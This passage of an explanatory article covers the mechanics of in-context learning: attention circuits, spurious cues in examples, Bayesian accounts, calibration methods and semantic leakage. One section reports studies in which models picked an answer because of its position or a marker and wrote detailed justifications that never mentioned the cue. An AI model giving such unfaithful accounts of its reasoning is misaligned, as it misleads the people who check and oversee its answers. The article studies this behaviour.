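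It failed when Gao and Gao used it to predict behaviour with eighteen examples, overestimating the share of attention that most heads put on the matching slots. One head put 0.18 of its attention on those slots when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. The extra examples mostly divided the same share among more slots. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this pattern.

No single reader is essential. Removing the most influential one lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. There are many readers apparently because each head's output is limited in strength. No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

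Strength is only part of the explanation. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen readers, amplifying the remaining three did not make up for the loss. The removed readers evidently carry information that those three lack.

### A gate that opens when a label repeats

Most text contains no list of labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Qwen3-4B copies labels reliably only when at least one label has appeared twice. It gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. The model could retrieve a label that had appeared only once, as long as the other labels repeated.

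In the gate that Gao and Gao describe, sixteen heads in the early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token. Later heads average the resulting signal over all the labels and add it to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, as a shift along a single direction. This shift changes the reader heads' queries so that the attention sink gets a lower score, leaving more attention for the labels.

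Lowering the sink's score can greatly increase copying. Suppose that a prompt has four examples, two of which match, that $L = 2$, and that the remaining text can be ignored. If the sink's score is 5, the formula gives the matching labels 9 per cent of the reader's attention and the sink nearly all the rest, so the reader copies very little. When Gao and Gao added the repeat signal to prompts in which no label repeated, the sink's score relative to the matching labels fell by between 1.75 and 3.65 in three readers. In the example, a fall of 3.25 would lower the sink's score to 1.75 and raise the matching labels' share to 66 per cent.

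Gao and Gao also asked why training would produce a gate. They trained small transformers, with 3.4 million weights, on an artificial version of the task. When the examples in the training data were always a reliable guide, the models learned the task without a gate. Gao and Gao then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed a gate. In ordinary text, a pairing that occurs only once is often a coincidence. A pairing that recurs is more likely to continue, so repetition is a simple test of whether a pattern is worth following, although a label may also repeat by chance.

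Gao and Gao explain only part of the gate. Removing the sixteen early heads moved the signal only about halfway to its level in prompts without a repeat, and they do not know where the other half comes from. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passed through the queries of the twenty readers they tested. The gate's strength also varies between models. When no label repeated, Llama still produced a label in 67 per cent of prompts, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen.

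### Heads that counteract the latest label

The attention heads that read the labels give more weight to recent examples. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last, so the last label gets roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first when both match equally well. The small GPT-3 model that was so sensitive to the order of film reviews also had a strong bias towards recent examples.

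In Qwen3-4B, another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, have the opposite effect and lower the score of whichever label appeared most recently. Removing all 24 raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly three times its original size, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Removing the brakes also made the model favour whichever label came last. The brakes therefore make the model less confident in the correct label on average, but they also make its answer depend less on the order of the examples.

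The correction works only on average. Reordering twelve examples left the mean margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the individual prompts. Someone who tries one prompt in one order could easily get an answer that depends on that order, even from a model that shows no recency effect on average.

Llama has a similar set of heads, although no single one stands out. Gao and Gao found that removing the strongest head alone changed the margin by 0.12 nats, but removing 24 heads together raised it by 1.90 nats.

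How training produces the brakes is unclear. Gao and Gao expected the brakes to strengthen with further training on prompts with many examples, where a preference for the last label hurts performance. After 400 steps of such training, the brakes were about as strong as in a comparison model trained on fewer examples.

### Labels that already mean something

Real labels are usually words with meanings of their own. In another set of prompts, Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", then swapped the two labels. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the examples in the prompt implied. With the natural labels, the examples and the meanings of the words support the same answer, so the margin is $R + P$, where $R$ is the effect of the examples and $P$ is the effect of the meanings. With swapped labels, the two effects conflict, so the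 margin is $R - P$. Half the sum of the two margins gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$.

They did this for four sizes of Qwen3 base model, averaging over animals and food and three other pairs of classes. All the figures are in nats:

| Weights | Natural labels | Swapped labels | Follows examples ($R$) | Follows meanings ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
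| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the effect of the examples and the pull of word meaning cancel, so neither answer has a clear advantage when the labels are swapped. Both effects grow with size, but the effect of the examples grows faster, so the 8-billion-parameter model follows swapped labels more often. All four models have readers, brakes and a working gate. The larger models seem to have the same parts in different relative strengths. The pull of word meaning comes mostly from outside the circuit, and the brakes suppress more of it in the larger models.

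Further training did not remove the conflict. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions, the examples had an effect of 7.30 nats and word meaning had an effect of 6.75, nearly the same ratio as in the base model. On their own, the heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model preserved 79 per cent of the examples' effect.

The account covers a narrow task, choosing between two labels for short sentences after at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao developed it in base models with 3 to 4 billion weights and extended it only within the Qwen3 family, up to 8 billion. They did not study instructions, long documents or open-ended answers. Their evidence is also stronger for Qwen than for SmolLM3 and Llama. Removing the heads that detect repeats lowered Qwen's margin on prompts with repeated labels, as the account predicts, but the corresponding experiments in the other two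 models showed no clear effect of this kind.

### How much copying explains

In Gao and Gao's prompts, the correct label always appears in the text, so the model can answer by retrieving it. Gao and Gao found no step that looked like fitting a rule or following a gradient. Many other tasks need an answer that isn't in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. Copying could produce only Athens or Beijing, so the model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then recall Cairo from its weights.

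A different set of attention heads, those that produce function vectors, seems to matter most here. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as "name the capital". To find these heads, researchers record a head's average output on correct examples of a task, then insert that output while the model reads examples with shuffled answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that adding the combined outputs of these heads to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task.

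Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the top 2 per cent of heads of each type, and in seven models the two groups did not overlap. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but much of that drop came from heads that scored highly as both types. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

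Olsson and colleagues' result seems to contradict this one because the two groups measured different things. Induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on how much better a model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, at least in models with more than 345 million weights. Function-vector heads had more effect on accuracy when the prompt contained examples of a task. A long text repeats many names and phrases, so a model can get much better at predicting its later tokens without getting better at new tasks.

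The two types may still be related. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Şahin and colleagues tested that idea by discouraging copying during training. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss whenever the model could have predicted it from an earlier matching pair of tokens. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text, one in the usual way and one with HAPAX. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost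 no effect on repetition in the first 5,000 steps, so the drop did not come merely from learning from fewer tokens.

On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appeared among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the correct answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 per cent and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1 per cent. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model dropped from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent, because much of its earlier score had come from repeating answers that appeared in the examples.

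A model can therefore learn to generalise from examples with much weaker copying, and strong copying can hurt when the answers in the prompt are wrong for the new case. The HAPAX model still did some copying, though, and one of its heads matched repeated tokens strongly, compared with twelve in the ordinary model. The main comparison also used only one training run for each model, and both models failed most of the tasks.

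Encouraging copying doesn't reliably help either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with up to a billion weights. The induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently perform better when given examples. Removing the strongest induction heads still did more harm than removing random heads, and did the most harm in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz did not separate heads that also produce function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt's result could explain some of that harm.

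Copying clearly matters when the task consists of repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial token sequences. Removing all the induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights doing no better than guessing, and severely weakened a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

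Even on such tasks, copying depends on more than attention. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the strongest induction head from small models damaged copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. In a model with 70 million weights, removing the MLP lowered the copying score by 2.16, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41. The comparison is uneven, because an MLP is much larger than one head and removing it disrupts other computations too. An MLP also can't bring in information from other positions, so it can't do the matching by itself. Still, the result rules out the idea that a single attention head accounts for the behaviour.

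Part of the dispute depends on what counts as an induction head. The test with random tokens finds heads that match identical tokens, but Gao and Gao's reader heads match sentences that share only a class. Gao and Gao regard these as induction heads in a broader sense and compare the signal that represents the new sentence's class to a function vector. In Llama, the sixteen heads that scored highest on a standard induction test suppressed label copying, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat. Counting only heads that pass the random-token test could therefore miss much of the copying based on meaning.

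Function vectors also depend on accidental features of the examples, such as their order. Wang and colleagues found that the function vector for a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its individual examples. In ordinary prompts, recent examples mostly had larger weights, although this tendency weakened as the number of examples grew from three to ten.

They also mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones. For instance, if the task is to capitalise words, "Paris" followed by "Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word". The function-vector heads gave more weight to the clear examples, and even more when the model could relate the examples to one another. This weighting can correct an accidental reading only if at least one example in the prompt rules it out.

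## Accidental regularities in the examples a prompt contains

Suppose a prompt contains six film reviews, three labelled Positive and three labelled Negative. By chance, the positive reviews are all short and the negative ones are all long. The user wants the model to judge sentiment, but judging by length would fit the examples just as well. The two rules give different labels to a short negative review. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) calls examples like these underspecified, because two features predict the labels equally well.

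### What makes an association spurious

An association between a feature and a label is spurious when the model relies on it even though the feature does not predict the label in the task at hand. The feature and the label may have occurred together in the prompt or in the training text.

The six reviews alone cannot show whether length meets this definition. If the user's other reviews come from a site where angry customers write longer reviews, length is some evidence of sentiment, and the model goes wrong only by giving it too much weight. If short and long reviews are equally likely to be positive, any reliance on length reduces accuracy. Experimenters test a model on cases where the two rules give different answers, such as short complaints and long compliments, and count how often it follows each rule.

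### The odds between two rules

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how much the examples can settle. Let $S$ be the sentiment rule and $L$ the length rule. After examples $D$, with texts $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the odds between the rules are

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, S)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, L)}$$

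Suppose that whoever labelled the reviews followed one of the two rules but made a mistake 5 per cent of the time. Both rules predict the label on each of the six reviews, so each review multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1. Six hundred more reviews of the same kind would not change the odds either. The choice between the rules depends entirely on the prior odds, $P(S)/P(L)$, which in a language model come from training.

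Now add a short negative review labelled Negative. The sentiment rule gives that label a probability of 0.95 and the length rule gives it 0.05, so this one review shifts the odds by 19 to 1 in favour of sentiment. The table shows how likely a Bayesian reasoner would be to label another short complaint Negative:

| Prior odds, sentiment to length | After the six reviews | After the extra review |
|---|---|---|
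| 4 to 1 | 77.0% | 93.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 to 19 | 9.5% | 50.0% |

In the last row, the reasoner starts out strongly expecting length to matter, and one clear counterexample only brings it to an even split.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models learn from a prompt in roughly this way. Most training documents keep to one pattern, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the same ability lets the model infer the pattern and continue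 with "Polish". The prediction is an average over all concepts $\theta$, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples $n$, as $e^{nr}$. Here $r$ is the average log ratio of an example's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one, and the weight shrinks only if $r$ is negative. In the six reviews, $r$ is zero for the length rule, so that rule's weight never falls. A prompt is also an unusual document, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof requires each example to provide enough information about the task to outweigh this mismatch.

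The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes in which an unseen state determines each token. It also assumes that the model matches the distribution of that text exactly and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts in the text. When Xie and colleagues trained small models on such artificial text, the models learned from examples in the prompt. However, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain.

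Real language models also sometimes fail a basic test of Bayesian learning. Suppose a model gives the next label a 70 per cent chance of being Positive. If it then writes several more examples and predicts again, the new predictions should still average 70 per cent, because a Bayesian reasoner cannot expect to learn anything from its own guesses. This rule, the martingale property, applies when the order of the examples carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that leading models of the time satisfied it over short continuations but drifted over longer ones in some settings.

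The simplest version of the account also implies that the order of the examples doesn't matter, because the product in the formula for the odds is the same in any order. It therefore doesn't fit the small GPT-3 model, whose accuracy depended heavily on the order of four reviews. But a Bayesian reasoner that expects order to matter could be sensitive to it, and the small models that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to order too.

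### Which rule models prefer

Si and colleagues measured the priors of two versions of GPT-3. Each prompt had 16 examples, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0, in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 cases in which the features disagreed. A model with no preference would follow each feature half the time. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over length and over the presence of a word such as "food". Both would probably have chosen the intended rule for the six film reviews, but only because their prior happened to match what the user wanted.

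On other tasks the prior depended on how OpenAI had trained the model. In one, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and in the examples one answer always went with text from government documents and the other with fiction. When the source suggested one answer and the relation between the sentences suggested the other, the base model, davinci, followed the source in 87.9 per cent of cases. The version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, did so in 28.7 per cent.

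Evidence in the prompt changed these preferences much less than expected under Bayes' rule. Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the feature they wanted the model to use. Assuming a 5 per cent error rate, eight such examples should multiply the odds in favour of that feature by $19^8$, or about 17 billion. When the feature was whether the two sentences shared their words, text-davinci-002 followed it in 51.9 per cent of cases, up from 39.2 per cent before the replacement.

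The model may barely have had a concept for that rule, which would violate one of the assumptions in Xie and colleagues' proof. Gao and Gao similarly found that features such as the third letter of a word never became usable keys. Naming the feature worked far better when the feature concerned meaning. When the labels were words describing the source of the text, rather than 1 and 0, text-davinci-002 followed the source in 95.5 per cent of cases, up from 28.7.

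### Stray words and the length of a review

A word or sentence irrelevant to the task can also become a cue. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts with four examples and added either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one of the labels. They then added the same text to test reviews whose correct label was the other one. Meta's OPT-13B labelled 96.0 per cent of film reviews correctly with ordinary prompts, but its accuracy fell to 75.4 per cent with the added word and 62.3 per cent with the added sentence. Adding the text only to the examples or only to the test reviews lowered accuracy only a little, so most of the drop came from pairing the text with a label.

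Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On product reviews, the added sentence lowered the accuracy of OPT-13B by 34.6 points and that of the smaller OPT-2.7B by 58.6. In prompts with eight examples, adding the sentence to one example hurt performance more than adding it to four. This fits the Bayesian account badly, because one coincidence is weaker evidence than four.

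Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models learn to associate length with class from the examples in a prompt. They used seven datasets and five open models of 2.7 to 8 billion weights. For each prompt, they chose the shortest examples of one class and the longest of the other, 16 in all, and they sorted the test cases into six groups by length. The models did worse on cases whose length did not match the examples of the same class. The bias generally appeared with about eight examples and grew as more were added. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Model size had no consistent effect across four OPT models.

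GPT-3's strong preference for sentiment over length is compatible with this. Si and colleagues measured which of two conflicting features influenced GPT-3 more. A weaker feature can still affect the answer when the main one doesn't clearly favor either option, and comparing accuracy across lengths can detect that. Most of Schoch and Ji's tasks were also harder than judging sentiment, since they involved deciding whether one sentence followed from another or meant the same thing.

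Examples in a prompt can counteract a length bias as well as create one. Schoch and Ji trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 further on 200 examples in which the texts in one class were short and those in the other were long, which gave it a length bias in its weights. They then countered the bias without more training by putting 16 examples with the opposite pairing in the prompt.

Stronger models also lose accuracy when the test cases don't resemble the examples. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o eight pairs of questions, each labelled by whether the two questions meant the same. GPT-4o labelled 83.7 per cent of further pairs from the same collection correctly, but only 65.2 per cent of pairs from PAWS, a dataset in which sentences often share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Accuracy fell less on a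 similar test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 91.0 per cent on ordinary cases to 88.1 per cent on cases designed so that relying on shared words fails.

Part of the drop on PAWS may be due to harder questions. Honda and Oka raised GPT-4o's PAWS score to 70.9 per cent by giving it examples with a justification for every possible label and having it write its own justifications for each label before choosing. The same method lowered its score to 78.9 per cent on the ordinary pairs, where the familiar patterns still worked.

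### When the right answer is always option A

The position of the right answer can also be an accidental regularity. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice example questions, reordering the options so that the right answer was always in the same place, such as option A. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that place for new questions too. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought, but never mentioned the pattern. When they chose a wrong option because of a bias in the prompt, they gave detailed arguments for it. Across the study's tasks, biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

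Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the test on newer models, some specially trained in reasoning (including QwQ-32B, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and some not (such as DeepSeek-V3). The researchers gave the models prompts with examples that always listed the right answer first. They asked each question in two versions, one where this pattern pointed to the right answer and one where it pointed to a wrong answer. Both kinds of model were about equally susceptible to the study's cues, and neither kind often mentioned the pattern when it changed their answer.

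The models mentioned an asterisk beside the right answer more often, and cultural or historical hints more often still. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on, but they have no theory of why the rates differ. Some of the influence of position may not depend on the examples. In related tests with pictures, the researchers found large gaps even when the examples had no pattern or there were no examples.

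Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested a more visible cue. They put a black square beside the right answer in a series of easy questions, then beside an option that might be wrong in a harder question. In cases where the model changed its answer to the marked option, Qwen's reasoning model mentioned the square's influence 17 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 25 per cent and Gemini's reasoning model 35 per cent. The highest rate among the non-reasoning models was 3 per cent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models change their answers for unrelated reasons in about 1 to 5 per cent of cases, so a few of the unexplained changes may have had nothing to do with the square.

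The newest models in these tests date from spring 2025, and the exact rates may well differ in later ones. But the experiments show why reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it has followed an accidental pattern. Reordering the options and asking again tests for this directly.

### When following a pattern is correct

If a black square has marked every right answer in a quiz so far, choosing the marked option is sensible. The frequency of the labels and the format of the examples are often informative too, so a model that ignored them would predict less accurately. Suppose three of four randomly chosen reviews are positive. Someone who considered every possible share of positive reviews equally likely before seeing them should, by Bayes' rule, give the next review a $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or two-thirds, chance of being positive. A model that leans towards Positive after reading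 those examples is making a correct inference, but an experimenter who tests it on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews will count the lean as a bias.

The same objection applies to many of the shortcut experiments. Tang and colleagues deliberately broke the pattern in their test reviews, so even a perfect reasoner would have made the same mistakes if it had taken the added sentence as a signal. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on that sentence. Whether this reliance was unreasonable depends on how clearly the rest of the prompt showed that the task was to judge sentiment.

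A model can also be right to follow a pattern but follow it too often. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small GPT-3 model a fact-completion task, repeating an answer from the prompt was often correct, but the model did it about twice as often as it should have. They call this tendency majority-label bias, and it can make one example worse than none. When they had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 topics, adding a single example lowered its average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent, because the model kept repeating that example's label.

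Recency bias is harder to justify when the examples are in random order, since the last one is no more informative than the first. In the same fact-completion task, GPT-3 repeated the answer from the first example 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and the answer from the fourth 16.1 points more often. Newer models can have the opposite bias, which is equally unjustified when the order is random. In Qwen2.5 experiments, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that predictions tended to shift away from recently seen labels (*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*). Qwen3-4B has attention heads that suppress the latest label.

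Common-token bias comes from the training data rather than from the examples in the prompt. It is a preference for answers that were frequent in training, such as "America" when the right answer is a less familiar place. Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it, although every topic was equally common in the test.

### Calibrating with an empty input

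These three biases usually shift all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 could label 94 per cent of film reviews correctly, but only if it answered Positive when the probability was above 0.68 instead of the usual 0.5. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any further labelled data. It keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the new review with an input that has no content, such as an empty string or "N/A". It then divides the probability of each label for the real review by its probability for the empty one:

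$$q_c = \frac{p_c / p_c^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_k p_k / p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

Suppose the model gives Positive a probability of 0.7 and Negative 0.3 on an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for Positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for Negative. Dividing each ratio by their sum, 2.190, gives 0.39 for Positive and 0.61 for Negative. The answer changes to Negative because the review made Positive less likely than the empty input did. With two labels, this is the same as requiring a probability above 0.7 before answering Positive. Across several tasks, contextual calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

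Calibration assumes that an input without content should make every label equally likely, and that the bias is the same for every real input. The first assumption fails when some labels are more common than others. If 70 per cent of the user's reviews are positive, the model's lean towards Positive may be correct, but calibration removes it.

The second fails when the model has linked the label to a feature of the review. Given the six reviews at the start of this section, a model that had picked up the length rule would probably label an empty input Positive, because it is shorter than any review. Calibration would then make Positive less likely for every review, including the long ones, which the length rule already biases toward Negative.

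Labels of more than one token cause another failure. A long label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually very small. Calibration divides it by the label's probability after an empty input, which is similarly small, and this can inflate the result enormously. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, extended contextual calibration to whole labels and found that the calibrated model almost always chose long ones. On the 14 topics, calibration cut the macro-F1 score of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 83.4 to 1.0. Macro-F1 is measured out of 100 and gives every class equal weight.

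The proposed method averages the probability per token, using the geometric mean, and then calibrates. On eight datasets, this raised Llama's average score from 54.2 without calibration to 63.5. It did worse than no calibration on two datasets with only four or five simple labels, and on one of these, news topics, the score fell from 83.8 to 78.0. The five examples in the prompt already covered all of those labels, so the correction was unnecessary.

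Many systems also choose different examples for each query, and each set of examples has its own bias. Contextual calibration can handle this only by testing several empty inputs with every new prompt. Tan and colleagues' method, surprise calibration, instead uses the probabilities that the model computes as it reads the examples. Just before each label $y_j$, the model already has a prediction based on the text $e_j$ and the earlier examples $D_{j-1}$. The surprise is

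$$-\log p(y_j \mid e_j, D_{j-1})$$

This has the same form as the training loss, so it is larger for labels to which the model gave a low probability. If the model updates its predictions in a roughly Bayesian way, an unlikely Positive label should shift them further towards Positive than a likely one does. Tan and colleagues inserted new examples into fixed prompts for four two-label tasks and found this relationship in all four.

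Surprise calibration passes these values to a small neural network, which learns from labelled data how much to raise or lower the log-probability of each label. It doesn't assume that all labels should be equally likely without an input, so the network can learn to keep a useful bias towards a common label. On eight datasets, it raised average accuracy by 4.59 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.54 points for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with no calibration. Unlike contextual calibration, it needs labelled data. Its correction also depends only on the examples, not on the new review, so it cannot remove a link between review length and a label.

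### Labels that contradict their own meaning

The ordinary meaning of a label can also mislead the model. If every example labels a positive review NEG and a negative one POS, the prompt's rule is consistent but conflicts with what the model learned about those words in training. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) summarises two earlier results that seem to conflict. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggested that models mostly ignore how texts and labels are paired. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models the size of GPT-3 could learn to follow flipped labels while smaller ones could not, so at least the large models used the pairing.

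Bayes' rule can account for both results. With random labels and a 5 per cent error rate, about half of the examples multiply the odds of the normal meaning by 19 and the other half divide them by 19, so the examples roughly cancel out and the model's prior determines the answer. Flipped labels all count against the normal meaning, and eight of them should overwhelm almost any prior. The small models in Wei and colleagues' study evidently gave the examples much less weight than this.

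Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on prompts whose examples had flipped labels, and concluded that the models cannot learn the reversed meaning. With eight normal examples, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights labelled 92.5 per cent of film reviews correctly. With eight flipped examples, it gave the true label for 47.4 per cent and the flipped label for 52.6 per cent. A single flipped example lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so adding more flipped examples did increase their effect.

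Krishna Kumar's main evidence for the conclusion is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. An answer counts toward this rate only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. That is impossible with two labels, so the rate would be zero for any model. The even split is more informative. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which contradicted the flipped examples, so a model that kept to the labels' normal meaning could reasonably have been following the instruction.

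Other experiments found that small models can learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including some with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion weights, improved at following flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped sentiment labels for financial news, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. A formula based on belief updating predicted how likely the model was to give the flipped label, with a correlation of 0.96 on data not used to fit the formula. In-context learning can therefore closely resemble Bayesian updating in one setting even though it breaks the martingale property in others.

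Gao and Gao gave the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model prompts with swapped labels and no instructions, and it favoured the meaning implied by the examples. Wei and colleagues had found this ability only in large models, so it now appears in much smaller recent ones, and it increases gradually with size. Someone who needs an unusual labelling rule can avoid most of the conflict between the examples and the labels' usual meanings by using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no strong meaning of their own.

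## Unrelated words that steer the output

Unlike invented labels, ordinary words have associations that a model learned in training. Mentioning such a word once can change what the model writes about something else, even if the prompt never pairs the two. Gonen and colleagues call this semantic leakage and define it as the undue influence of the meaning of words in the prompt on the generated text.

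### Measuring semantic leakage

In the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the word under test, or concept, is "koalas". The control prompt is "His favorite food is". A similarity measure then rates how close the concept is in meaning to the model's answer to each prompt, and each pair of answers gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}_{\text{test}} > \mathrm{sim}_{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}_{\text{test}} = \mathrm{sim}_{\text{control}} \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}_{\text{test}} < \mathrm{sim}_{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

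The Leak-Rate is the average score, as a percentage. GPT-4o completed the koala prompt with "eucalyptus leaves". Suppose it completed the control with "pizza", and "koalas" has a similarity of 0.6 to "eucalyptus leaves" and 0.1 to "pizza". The pair then scores 1. If the concept had no effect, the two answers would be equally likely to be closer to it, and the Leak-Rate would be about 50 per cent.

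If a share $f$ of the pairs always leaked and the rest fell either way by chance, the Leak-Rate would be $f + (1-f)/2$. A rate of 75 per cent would therefore correspond to leakage in half the pairs, not three-quarters. The score also ignores the size of the difference, so a faint link counts as much as an absurd one.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts about colours, animals, food, songs, jobs and idioms, and tried them on 13 GPT and Llama models. They used three similarity measures. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and an embedding model from OpenAI turn each text into a single vector and compare the vectors. The table gives some of the Leak-Rates, in per cent:

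| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

All 13 models had Leak-Rates well above 50 per cent on every measure, but the amount of leakage depends on the measure. By the simple calculation above, GPT-4o's three rates correspond to leakage in 54, 41 and 70 per cent of pairs. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged which answer was closer to the concept. Their judgements gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B a Leak-Rate of 66.7 per cent, lower than any of the automatic measures gave.

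Meta's Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the base versions, although the difference for Llama 2 13B could have been chance. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards answers that seem more informative, and "eucalyptus leaves" is more specific than "pizza". They have not tested this explanation.

### Is "school bus driver" a mistake?

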